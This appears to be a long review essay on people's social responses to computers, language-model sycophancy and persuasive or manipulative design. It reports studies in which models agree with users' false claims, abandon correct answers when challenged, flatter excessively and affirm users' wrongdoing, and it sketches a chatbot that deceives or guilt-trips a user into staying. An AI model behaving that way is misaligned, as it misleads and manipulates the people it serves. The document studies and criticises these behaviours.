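In 1992 Nass described such results as anthropomorphism among "computer-sophisticated individuals". Four years later he and Reeves rejected the term, because they took it to mean the mistaken belief that an inanimate object is human, which they thought was rare. They argued that the brain evolved to treat anything that acts socially as a person, since for nearly all of human history it was one, and that people must make an effort to think otherwise. As an example, they described a US senator who listened to testimony from a hand puppet, Lamb Chop, and then asked the puppeteer whether she agreed. Nass and Moon (2000) called this behaviour mindless, meaning that people apply social rules automatically, and argued that neither anthropomorphism nor deliberate social behaviour could explain the findings.

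Part of this dispute is about what "anthropomorphism" means. Most later researchers would apply the word to a person who credits a chatbot with understanding, even if that person never believes it is human. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies on chatbots and found that their definitions of the term converge on the attribution of human qualities.

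In this broader sense, people may well attribute minds to machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attributing agency, such as planning and self-control, from attributing experience, such as pain and pleasure. A user might believe that a chatbot can plan but not that it can feel pain. The paper also proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind coherent, responsive language, much as people see faces in clouds. People may do this even when they know better. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described something more deliberate, the intentional stance, in which a person predicts what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

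Experiments have not settled whether people treat machines as people out of mindless habit or because they attribute human qualities to them. Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, varied whether a health website had a human-like agent and how interactive it was. They found evidence of mindless anthropomorphism, which affected how credible people judged the site's information to be. But the usual measures are crude. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism*, a 2023 experiment with health-care chatbots, counted ratings such as "humanlike" and "conscious" as mindful anthropomorphism and ratings such as "likable" and "friendly" as mindless. Human-like wording raised both scores by about a point. However, someone can call a letter friendly without unconsciously taking it for a person, so the second score is weak evidence of what goes on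 in a user's mind. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) describe the findings as mixed, and Lombard and Xu suggest combining the two explanations.

### Objections and failed replications

The politeness experiment compared two ways of rating a computer but had no human tutor, so it could not show that people treat computers as they treat each other. *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) compared how people treat computers with how they treat other people. In the experiment, 130 undergraduates imagined surviving a plane crash in the desert and ranked 12 salvaged items by usefulness. Each student typed a comment on every item and received a reply from a prepared script. Some students believed the replies came from a computer program, and others believed they came from a student next door.

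Students who thought they were talking to a person made an average of 11.9 statements that were hostile or concerned the relationship, such as compliments, personal remarks, advice and commands. Those who thought they were talking to a program made 2.8 and wrote shorter comments, averaging 28 words instead of 35. The difference was greatest when assertive students received bossy replies. They made nearly three hostile remarks on average when they thought the replies came from a person, but the same replies hardly bothered them when they thought they came from a computer.

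This is strong evidence against the book's slogan that media equal real life, because the only difference was what the students believed. People may still show some social behaviour towards machines, since the figure of 2.8 is above zero. Shechtman and Horowitz suggested that habit, pretence or ordinary language use might produce some social behaviour with any partner, and that the wish to build a relationship adds much more when the partner seems human.

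Later evidence has also cast doubt on the politeness effect itself. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), repeated the experiment in the Netherlands with the original scripts. The table compares this version with the one published in 1994.

| | 1994 | Heyselaar |
|---|---|---|
| People answering on the same computer | 10 | 74 |
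| People answering on a different computer | 10 | 58 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Average spread of ratings, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average spread of ratings, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The 1994 figures imply a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for such a minor courtesy, and studies with groups of ten often exaggerate effects. The new study found no gap, although its sample was large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting one of half a standard deviation.

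Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. Some other results fit, such as a 2005 study that found social treatment of a voice-activated navigation system and a 2021 study that found none with robots. A 2003 study that found none with a text chatbot fits less well, since few people were used to chatbots then. The original effect may also have been small or absent all along, which a replication 30 years later cannot rule out. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers are connected. Consistent with this, both groups' ratings resemble those of the polite group in 1994, though comparing students from different countries and decades is risky.

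Related experiments have mostly found weaker effects or none. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers*, in an atlas of replications, reports that Leichtmann and Nitsch failed to replicate the effect with robots in 2020. In *One size fits all* (2026), people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still made the chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original study.

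*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) revised the theory to say that people can develop habits specific to media instead of always borrowing the ones they use with other people. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) describes this revision but still predicts that the original theory will hold for chatbots, because they are new. If novelty is the reason, the effect should fade as people get used to chatbots.

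### What carries over to fluent chatbots

The best summary of how people treat machines compared with humans is *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026). It pooled the results of 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. With artificial partners, people were less generous and helpful (by 0.65 standard deviations), less morally engaged (0.38) and less inclined to attribute agency (0.71) or responsibility (0.51) to them. But there was no significant difference in behavioural trust (0.02), self-disclosure (0.03) or social alignment, a category that includes taking a partner's advice.

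People seem to withhold consideration from machines more than trust or confidences. The politeness experiment tested consideration, which matters little for the safety of users. Overreliance and dependence depend more on what people accept from a machine and confide to it, and the evidence there gives much better support to the old claim that people treat machines as they treat people. This doesn't prove that anthropomorphism causes the trust, because people may simply place equal trust in partners that perform equally well. The searches also ended in February 2024, so the studies include few conversations with recent language models.

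*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Google Research, directly tested the effects of humanlike design. The researchers first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. When asked to rate the chatbot, 75 percent called it conscious to some degree. Yet when participants described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). A questionnaire that asks about consciousness can apparently lead people to call a chatbot conscious when they would not have done so unprompted.

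In a second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries talked to versions of a chatbot that differed in how human-like they were. The most human-like version had a name, wrote informally, varied its response times and showed warmth. People rated it as more human-like and sent it more messages, but they did not think it was more competent or conscious. They also did not entrust it with more points in a game with real incentives. It may have raised trust among Brazilian participants and lowered it among Japanese participants, but only about 100 people per country used each version, so these results are tentative.

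These results weaken the claim that a human manner leads people to anthropomorphise a machine and that anthropomorphising it leads them to over-trust it. The link to engagement looks better supported, and engagement is the more likely route to attachment. But the conversations were short, trivial and limited to text, and nobody sought medical advice or comfort. A 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which Ferrario and colleagues summarise, found that human-like cues in text chatbots have a small positive effect on social responses, including trust and rapport, and that the effect varies with the kind of cue and the task.

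Today's chatbots also do things that neither ELIZA nor the Stanford computers could. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments typically used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots adapt to a user over time. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) notes that a language model can flatter users by working their own opinions into its replies instead of giving generic praise. Freire and colleagues discuss a claim by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of a mind quickly disappears in a conversation with ELIZA but survives with a language model. They reply that better performance does not make it correct to attribute a mind to the model, and may just strengthen the illusion.

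### Playing along and saying thank you

A user may treat a companion chatbot as a lover and say, truthfully, that it is a game. She has no false belief, so she does not anthropomorphise in Reeves and Nass's narrow sense. In the broader sense, she attributes feelings to the chatbot only within the fiction, but she can still come to need it. Reeves and Nass observed that a film frightens people who know it is only a film, and that reminding oneself of this makes the plot hard to follow. This user would learn nothing new from a notice that the chatbot is not a person. Whether she is at risk depends on whether the game affects the rest of her life, for instance whether she follows the chatbot's advice about her marriage or gives up sleep to keep talking.

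A user may thank a chatbot out of habit. Reeves and Nass could count this as a social response, but the user need not be attributing human qualities to the chatbot. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave* (2025) questions the assumption that people who behave socially towards an AI assistant fail to distinguish it from a person. Courtesy can also be practical, since *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that rude prompts worsen a model's performance. Thanks alone are therefore poor evidence of anthropomorphism, and even poorer evidence of danger. Hesitating to contradict the chatbot, or keeping a subscription for fear of hurting it, would be stronger evidence.

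## Flattery and sycophancy

Social psychologists studied how people win one another's favour long before anyone tested flattery by computer. A standard early work is Edward Jones's 1964 book on ingratiation, which means behaving strategically so that someone will like you. Jones noted that people usually do this for a practical reason, such as getting a date, a loan, a raise or a good grade.

*Ingratiation as a political tactic*, an article on office politics, lists four common tactics: praising the other person, doing favours, agreeing with their opinions and presenting oneself well. Praise is flattery when it is insincere. Psychologists call insincere agreement "opinion conformity". According to a teaching text from JoVE, a publisher of science videos, ingratiators avoid suspicion by agreeing on key issues and disagreeing on minor ones. Their flattery works best when the other person wants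 approval but lacks confidence.

### Praise from a computer

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether flattery works when it comes from a computer. Forty-one people did a cooperative task with a computer, which gave each of them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments were unrelated to their performance. Even so, compared with people who got generic feedback, they reported better moods, rated their own performance higher, and thought better of the interaction and the computer. Sincere praise had much the same effects.

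The study was too small to fully support these conclusions. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 14 people. A comparison of two groups that small has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. The advantage of flattery over generic feedback may be real, but the experiment probably exaggerated its size. The evidence that flattery and sincere praise had similar effects is even weaker. Even if those two groups had identical averages, the true difference could have been as much as three-quarters of a standard deviation either way. Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from humans, but they relied on earlier psychology research for the effects of human flattery.

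The basic effect has support beyond the 41 people in the 1997 experiment. In Lee (2008), people played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some got strictly factual feedback and others got praise as well. Lee described the results as consistent with the 1997 experiment.

*The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass and Yen's popular book based on such experiments, describes a study in which people thought a flattering computer was as smart as an accurate one, even though the researchers had told them the flattering computer could not evaluate anything. Nass and Yen had evidence that empty praise inflates people's opinion of their own work, and they turned it into advice on getting along with others: "don't hesitate to praise, even if you're not sure the praise is accurate".

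### Where warranted agreement ends

A human flatterer is insincere and wants something, but neither condition is easy to apply to a language model. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word "sycophant" to ancient Athens, where it came to mean someone who made false accusations for personal advantage, and point out that this idea assumes a human motive. Researchers who study models therefore define sycophancy by what the model does.

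The clearest case of sycophancy is agreement with a factual error. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees, although it answers 6 when nobody suggests an answer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, call this sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6, agreeing would be genuine agreement. If the model did not know the answer, agreeing would be a sign of ignorance, so the researchers tested models only on questions they could answer unprompted. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, and it can occur without agreement, as when a model calls the user brilliant and then corrects the sum.

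A model can change its answer after a user objects without being sycophantic, since the user may have supplied a good argument or may know more about the subject. The agreement is unwarranted when it results from the user's wishes or persistence rather than from evidence. Researchers can test for this by keeping the evidence the same and varying only what the user seems to want. This test would miss a model that calls every poem a masterpiece, because its praise would be the same whatever the user wanted.

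Judging praise therefore requires a standard for how much is due. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, base theirs on the quality of the user's contribution, V, and the ability one would expect of that user, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified form,

warranted praise = a / (1 + e^−(b + k(V − E))),

where a, b and k are constants fitted to human judgments. Excess praise is whatever the model gives beyond that amount. With a = 1, b = 0 and k = 4 as an illustration, a child with an expected ability of 0.2 who solves a sum correctly deserves praise of 0.96. A mathematics professor with an expected ability of 1 deserves 0.5 for the same sum. Praise of 0.9 is therefore fine for the child and excessive by 0.4 for the professor.

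The constants reflect a social norm that people disagree about. Two experienced American schoolteachers judged whether the praise in replies was excessive. Their agreement score was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they agreed less with the researchers than with each other. By the researchers' measure, 12 percent of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15 percent from GPT-5.4 contained excessive praise. The rate varied far more by subject than by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 42 percent of replies about moral reasoning and in 0.3 percent of replies about chemistry.

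Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use "social sycophancy" to mean excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it disagrees with their statement but affirms their actions. Some validation is warranted. Telling a bereaved user that grief is natural is true and kind, but assuring someone that they were right to lie to a friend needs some support from the facts. Because personal advice has no set of correct answers to check against, the usual standard is what other people would say about the case.

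### Why training can reward agreement

Raters can favour agreement because they enjoy it, or because they cannot tell that a confident, agreeable reply is false. Preference training can pass either tendency on to the model. Ajeya Cotra suggested in a 2021 essay that training on human approval might produce sycophants. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues measured the behaviour by giving models short biographies of imaginary users, such as a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT, and checking whether the models' answers to multiple-choice questions shifted towards each user's likely views.

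Later papers describe the 2022 result in different ways. Batzner and colleagues say that the 2022 paper introduced sycophancy as a bias resulting from RLHF. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) say that it found that large models agreed with users' opinions before any preference training, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement.

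In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) moved from imaginary biographies to more realistic requests. They tested five assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on four tasks.

| Task | What the user does | Sycophantic result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Says that they like, dislike, wrote or did not write a poem, argument or mathematical solution | The assessment becomes kinder or harsher to match |
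| Challenge | Doubts an answer and asks whether the assistant is sure | The assistant apologizes for a correct answer or abandons it |
| Answers | Suggests an answer while admitting to being unsure | Accuracy shifts with the suggestion |
| Mimicry | Asks about a poem but names the wrong poet | The reply repeats the wrong name without correcting it |

The assistants showed sycophancy on all four tests. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when the user challenged its answer. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The mimicry test used 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly, so ignorance does not explain their errors. If a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could identify Donne as the author would still discuss the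 poem as Plath's.

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the one they found more helpful. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the human choice:

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum of weight × feature)).

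Each feature is 1 if reply A has more of it, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. The formula predicted 71 percent of choices in data not used to fit it, about as well as a large preference model (also called a reward model) trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The raters also favoured truthfulness.

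No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 percent. Training can amplify even this small effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56 percent preference corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.24 points. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analysed, that advantage would raise agreement with a false claim from 30 percent to about 35 percent when β is 1 and 83 percent when β is 10. This calculation leaves out the effect of truthfulness, which would reduce agreement with the false claim.

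Sharma and colleagues then tested how the preference model behind Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with false claims. They collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a brief correction and had a model generate both a helpful correction that explained the error and a persuasive, sycophantic reply that endorsed it. The preference model scored the sycophantic reply above the brief correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the helpful correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply above the helpful correction 45 percent of the time.

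The 95 percent figure is more striking but less informative than the 45 percent figure, because it comes from comparing a detailed, polished falsehood with a bare correction. The researchers had also chosen each sycophantic reply as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The 45 percent figure comes from a fairer comparison, though it too involves unusually persuasive falsehoods. Human raters also usually chose the helpful correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were judging a reply to somebody else's mistake. Their errors therefore show that a good argument can persuade people of something false, but are little evidence of whether people enjoy agreement with their own views.

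Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers generated up to 32 replies and kept the one that the Claude 2 preference model scored highest, two kinds of sycophancy declined. They declined further when the researchers added a request for truthful replies to the text that the preference model scored. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and mimicry increased, but some sycophancy was present from the start. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably contributed to sycophancy, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

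### What happens at each stage of training

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tracked sycophancy through training. They tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have learned only to predict text, to the released assistants. The training between these two stages is called post-training, and it usually consists of fine-tuning on example answers followed by preference training.

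They separated two quantities that earlier tests had combined. A model's lead is how strongly it favours its own answer over the one the user suggests, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 80 percent and the user's wrong answer 10 percent, its lead is about 2.1. With probabilities of 50 and 30 percent, the lead is about 0.5. A push of 1.5 would change the second answer but not the first, even though the user influenced the model equally in both cases.

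Every base model gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. After post-training, the released model ranked a pair of suggestions the same way as its base model in 196 of 200 comparisons. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, so much of that effect was not deference. Post-training also made the margin by which models favored their original answers two to twenty times as large, so released models could change fewer answers even if they gave the user's claim just as much weight.

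The results differed in conversation, where the researchers responded to a model's correct answer by saying they didn't think it was right and asking if it was sure. Most of the base models they could test gave up 20 percent or less of their correct answers, and almost none of the firmest fifth. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 percent of the firmest. Objections that named an alternative answer had an even stronger effect, with post-trained models switching to that answer 61 to 100 percent of the time.

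Much of the disagreement over the 2022 result comes from the difference between two behaviors. Perez and colleagues tested agreement with views stated in the prompt, which base models already show, while capitulation to an objection appears mainly after post-training. Preference training is not the only cause of capitulation. In the Tülu 3 model family, capitulation was worst after fine-tuning on example answers and fell during preference training, while in OLMo 2 it rose at every stage. The main tests used small models that picked a letter from a list without reasoning first, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

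Agreement and praise also seem to have separate mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity in examples with and without each behaviour, and used the average difference as a direction they could strengthen or weaken. Strengthening sycophantic agreement barely affected praise or genuine agreement, and strengthening either of those barely affected sycophantic agreement. Jones's successors distinguished flattery from opinion conformity because people use them differently. The distinction matters to developers because a model that has stopped endorsing incorrect sums may still flatter its users.

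### Advice about personal conflicts

In a March 2026 paper in Science, Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy toward people who ask for advice about their lives. They first compared 11 models with human advisers on three collections of text: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

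On the advice questions, humans endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the paper reports the models' rate as 48 percent higher. It labels this as a difference from the human baseline, which suggests that the gap is in percentage points and that the models' rate was about 87 percent. The models also endorsed 51 percent of the Reddit posters and 47 percent of the harmful actions. These rates count only replies that explicitly took a side. For harmful actions, the typical model took a side in 1,432 of 6,560 cases, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the statements.

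The Reddit comparison has a further weakness, because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The human endorsement rate was therefore zero by design, whereas choosing at random between endorsing and not endorsing would have given a rate of about half. The result shows that the models often disagreed with the community, but the advice questions give better evidence that the models favour the user.

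Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would have blamed them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

| Change with the sycophantic reply | Imagined conflict, first study | Imagined conflict, second study | Real conflict |
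|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the history and had a stake in the outcome. Even there, one conversation reduced willingness to make amends by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of people who got the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who got the sycophantic one. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and said they were about 13 percent more likely to return to that adviser with similar questions, though nobody tracked whether they did.

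Neither a warm, human-like style nor the belief that a person wrote the reply changed the effect on people's judgment of the conflict. Participants had less trust in replies they thought came from an AI but were influenced just as much, so anthropomorphism does not seem necessary for this harm.

The largest doubt about these experiments is that they compared sycophancy only with disapproval, so they cannot separate the effect of affirming people from the effect of criticizing them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. Among its 1,099 participants, one sycophantic conversation did not make people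 blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The study did not measure quite the same things as Cheng and colleagues did, but its result suggests that criticism caused some of the difference they found. If so, an impartial chatbot might not produce many more apologies than a flattering one.

The evidence that people like sycophancy is stronger. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which they wanted to continue with, 55 percent chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. A company that trains on such choices will move its model towards agreement, even if its users would say they want honesty.

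### Whether people notice

In 2025, Batzner and colleagues objected that research on sycophancy had left out the people supposedly being flattered. They identified five ways researchers had measured sycophancy, including imaginary user biographies, "are you sure?" questions and ratings by another language model. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. They recommended a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies without human judgments.

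Part of this criticism is right. A model that changes its answer after "are you sure?" might be unreliable rather than sycophantic, and Batzner and colleagues note that the test does not distinguish the two. Praise and validation also depend on context, which a count of answer changes cannot capture. But users' perception is a poor test of whether sycophancy has occurred. A wrong answer given to suit the user does harm whether or not the user notices, and possibly more if they don't. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which is the impression skilled human flatterers try to give.

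In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) answered the call for human judgments by developing a questionnaire with 877 raters. Each rater read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and scored the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". The eight statements in the final questionnaire fall into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. In the second study, chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored about 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for chatbots instructed to challenge the user.

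Raters trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two samples) and excited ones somewhat more. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust, but raters associated it with empathy. People therefore seem to penalize obvious fawning but not uncritical agreement. A developer who responded only to complaints would probably remove the fawning first and leave the agreement, which may be more harmful.

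The scale does not measure sincerity, although dictionaries define sycophancy partly by insincerity. The researchers dropped their questions about sincerity because the answers did not fit consistently with the rest. The raters were also onlookers, whom researchers on ingratiation have used as a comparison group because they may react differently from the person being flattered. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues came closer to the recipient's view by asking participants, after three weeks of conversations, to rate how much their own chatbot had validated and challenged them.

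Rehani and colleagues also used three language models to score 838 conversations with the questionnaire. All three models' scores distinguished the sycophantic chatbots from the others, but by a wider margin than people's scores did. Excitement ratings from people in the second study differed by 0.4 points, while GPT-4's differed by 2.2 points. Automated scoring can sort conversations cheaply, but it does not yet reproduce how people perceive them.

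### What the 1997 experiment anticipated

People can respond to praise even when they know it is empty, a finding that Fogg and Nass anticipated and that still matters for chatbots. Cheng and colleagues propose notices and education about sycophancy as possible remedies, but participants in the 1997 Fogg and Nass experiment were told about as clearly as possible that the praise was empty, and the flattery still worked. The experiment had only 41 participants, so it cannot rule out that such notices help a little, but it is a reason to test them before relying on them.

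Fogg and Nass's experiment could not show that a machine might learn to flatter through training. It also concerned praise for a task, which involved no false belief and nobody the participant had wronged. Fogg and Nass measured how people felt about themselves and the computer, and flattery seemed beneficial on those measures. Cheng and colleagues found the same warm reactions but also asked what people intended to do about the person they had wronged.

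## Persuasion, dark patterns and manipulation

Flattery from a computer changes how people feel about it. In the 1990s, the Stanford researchers who studied this effect also tested whether a computer could change what people do. Online sellers have an obvious interest in the answer. Influence can be legitimate, as it is when doctors and teachers use it every day, so the ethical question is largely how it works.

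### Four ways to keep a user talking

Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed. The chatbot could try to keep her in several ways.

| Influence | How it works | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives her a reason that she can weigh | "You wanted to finish your speech tonight, and only one paragraph is left." |
| Deception | Gives her a false belief | "This conversation won't be saved," when it will be |
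| Coercion | Threatens her or removes the option of leaving | "If you go, I'll delete everything you've written." |
| Manipulation | Exploits a weakness such as guilt | "Please don't go. I'll be so lonely." |

The categories overlap. The plea is also deceptive if the chatbot cannot feel lonely, but the plea may work even on a user who knows that, just as flattery worked on people who knew it was empty.

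Whether the plea counts as manipulation depends on the definition. ACM (2023), a society of computing professionals, lists several definitions of "dark patterns" that differ on whether intent matters. Harry Brignull, the designer who coined the term, described interfaces carefully crafted to trick users. By that standard, the plea counts only if somebody at the company designed it. Under California's privacy rules, an interface is a dark pattern if it substantially impairs a person's autonomy or choice, whatever the business intended. Those rules concern consent to the use of personal data, but by the same test, a plea that nobody planned would count if its effect was large enough.

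The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Under that definition, a chatbot's open plea to keep talking doesn't seem to be manipulation, unless it hides the company's interest in longer conversations. The definition used here, influence that bypasses or exploits judgment, requires neither intent nor secrecy, so the plea counts. A definition based on effect still has to distinguish influence that impairs a choice from influence that only changes it, because a good reason also changes what people do.

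### Captology

Fogg (1997), in *Captology*, named a new field after the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts. An attempt requires intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them.

Fogg held that machines have no intentions, and that a computer is persuasive only when people intend it to persuade. That intent may come from the designer, as with a video game meant to teach children healthy habits, or from someone who passes the device on, such as a mother who gives her son an electronic organizer hoping he will become tidier. It may also come from the user, such as a dieter who buys a calorie counter.

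The first experiment to show that these social techniques could change behaviour, and not just attitudes, used the rule that people should help those who have helped them. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 76 people look for information with a computer that appeared to search the web. The computer found very useful material for half of them and mediocre material for the other half. Participants could then help a computer by doing as many colour comparisons as they liked on its screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette suited to human eyes. Half worked on the computer that had searched for them, and half on an identical one.

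| After a very useful search | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons completed | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Seconds spent | 104.4 | 60.3 |
| Correct answers | 4.47 | 3.19 |

Fogg and Nass found that people made more mistakes when helping a computer that had done a poor search for them than when helping a different computer. They called this retaliation.

Each group had only 19 people, and the published statistics look wrong. The t value of 14.60 for the number of comparisons would imply a gap of about 4.7 standard deviations between the groups, which is hard to believe. If 14.60 is the square of t, which would fit the paper's stated significance levels better, the gap is about 1.2 standard deviations. That is still very large for a favour to a machine. Heyselaar also did not find the related politeness effect, which is another reason for caution.

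Fogg and Nass left the question of when such persuasion is ethical to later research, but still offered design advice. They suggested that designers could present a system's ordinary work as a favour, so the system might not need to do anything extra for its users. Designers could also bring in a different on-screen agent after a poor performance, to avoid retaliation. Both suggestions would exploit a social rule where it doesn't apply, because users have no real debt to repay and the different agent is not really a new party.

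Fogg treated persuasion by computer as a risk. His 1998 paper listed who gains and who loses from several products. For example, a casino gains from a slot machine that uses animation and narration to make gambling more compelling, while the gambler loses time and money. He asked designers to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom, and asked researchers to act as watchdogs. His book *Persuasive Technology* (2003) has a chapter on ethics that includes six concerns specific to computers. Two of them apply well to a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay. Computers can be proactively persistent, and they can affect people's emotions without being affected in return, whereas a friend who begs someone to stay may relent on seeing how tired she is.

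Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed more detailed tests in 1999. Gray, Kou and colleagues, in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), cite them as an early attempt to guard against "dark" uses of persuasive technology. In brief, the tests are:

- Neither the motive nor the intended outcome may be one that would be unethical if a person did the persuading without technology.
- The creators must take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted.
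- They must respect users' privacy as much as their own, and anything that passes personal information to others needs close scrutiny.
- They should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
- The technology must not misinform people, even for their own good.
- The creators should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

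Even a well-meant design can fail these tests. A bathroom scale that showed a teenage girl a weight below her real one, to protect her from an eating disorder, would fail the test of accuracy. The pleading chatbot fails the same test if it says it is lonely when it is not. It probably fails the disclosure test too, since it does not mention that the company profits when the user stays. The exception to disclosure is the weak point, because a designer who is sure of his goal can always invoke it.

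### Fogg's students and his critics

Fogg taught designers how to influence people while warning about the dangers. WNYC Studios' *A History of Persuasion* describes his 2007 class on Facebook, which had recently opened its platform to outside apps. Teams of students built apps, and one that let people send their friends points for "hotness" reached five million users and earned a million dollars from advertising. His students went on to work at Facebook, Google and Uber, and one co-founded Instagram. The critic Freed (2018) reports that in January 2018 Fogg was still boasting on his website of Instagram's influence on more than 800 million people, and that the passage later disappeared.

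Fogg told WNYC that he had never taught people how to keep users on their devices. He compared his critics to people who blame a climate researcher for climate change. On his website, he says that he warned the US Federal Trade Commission about future technologies in 2006, that his book was mostly ignored, and that in 2009 his interests moved from persuasive technology to human behaviour in general.

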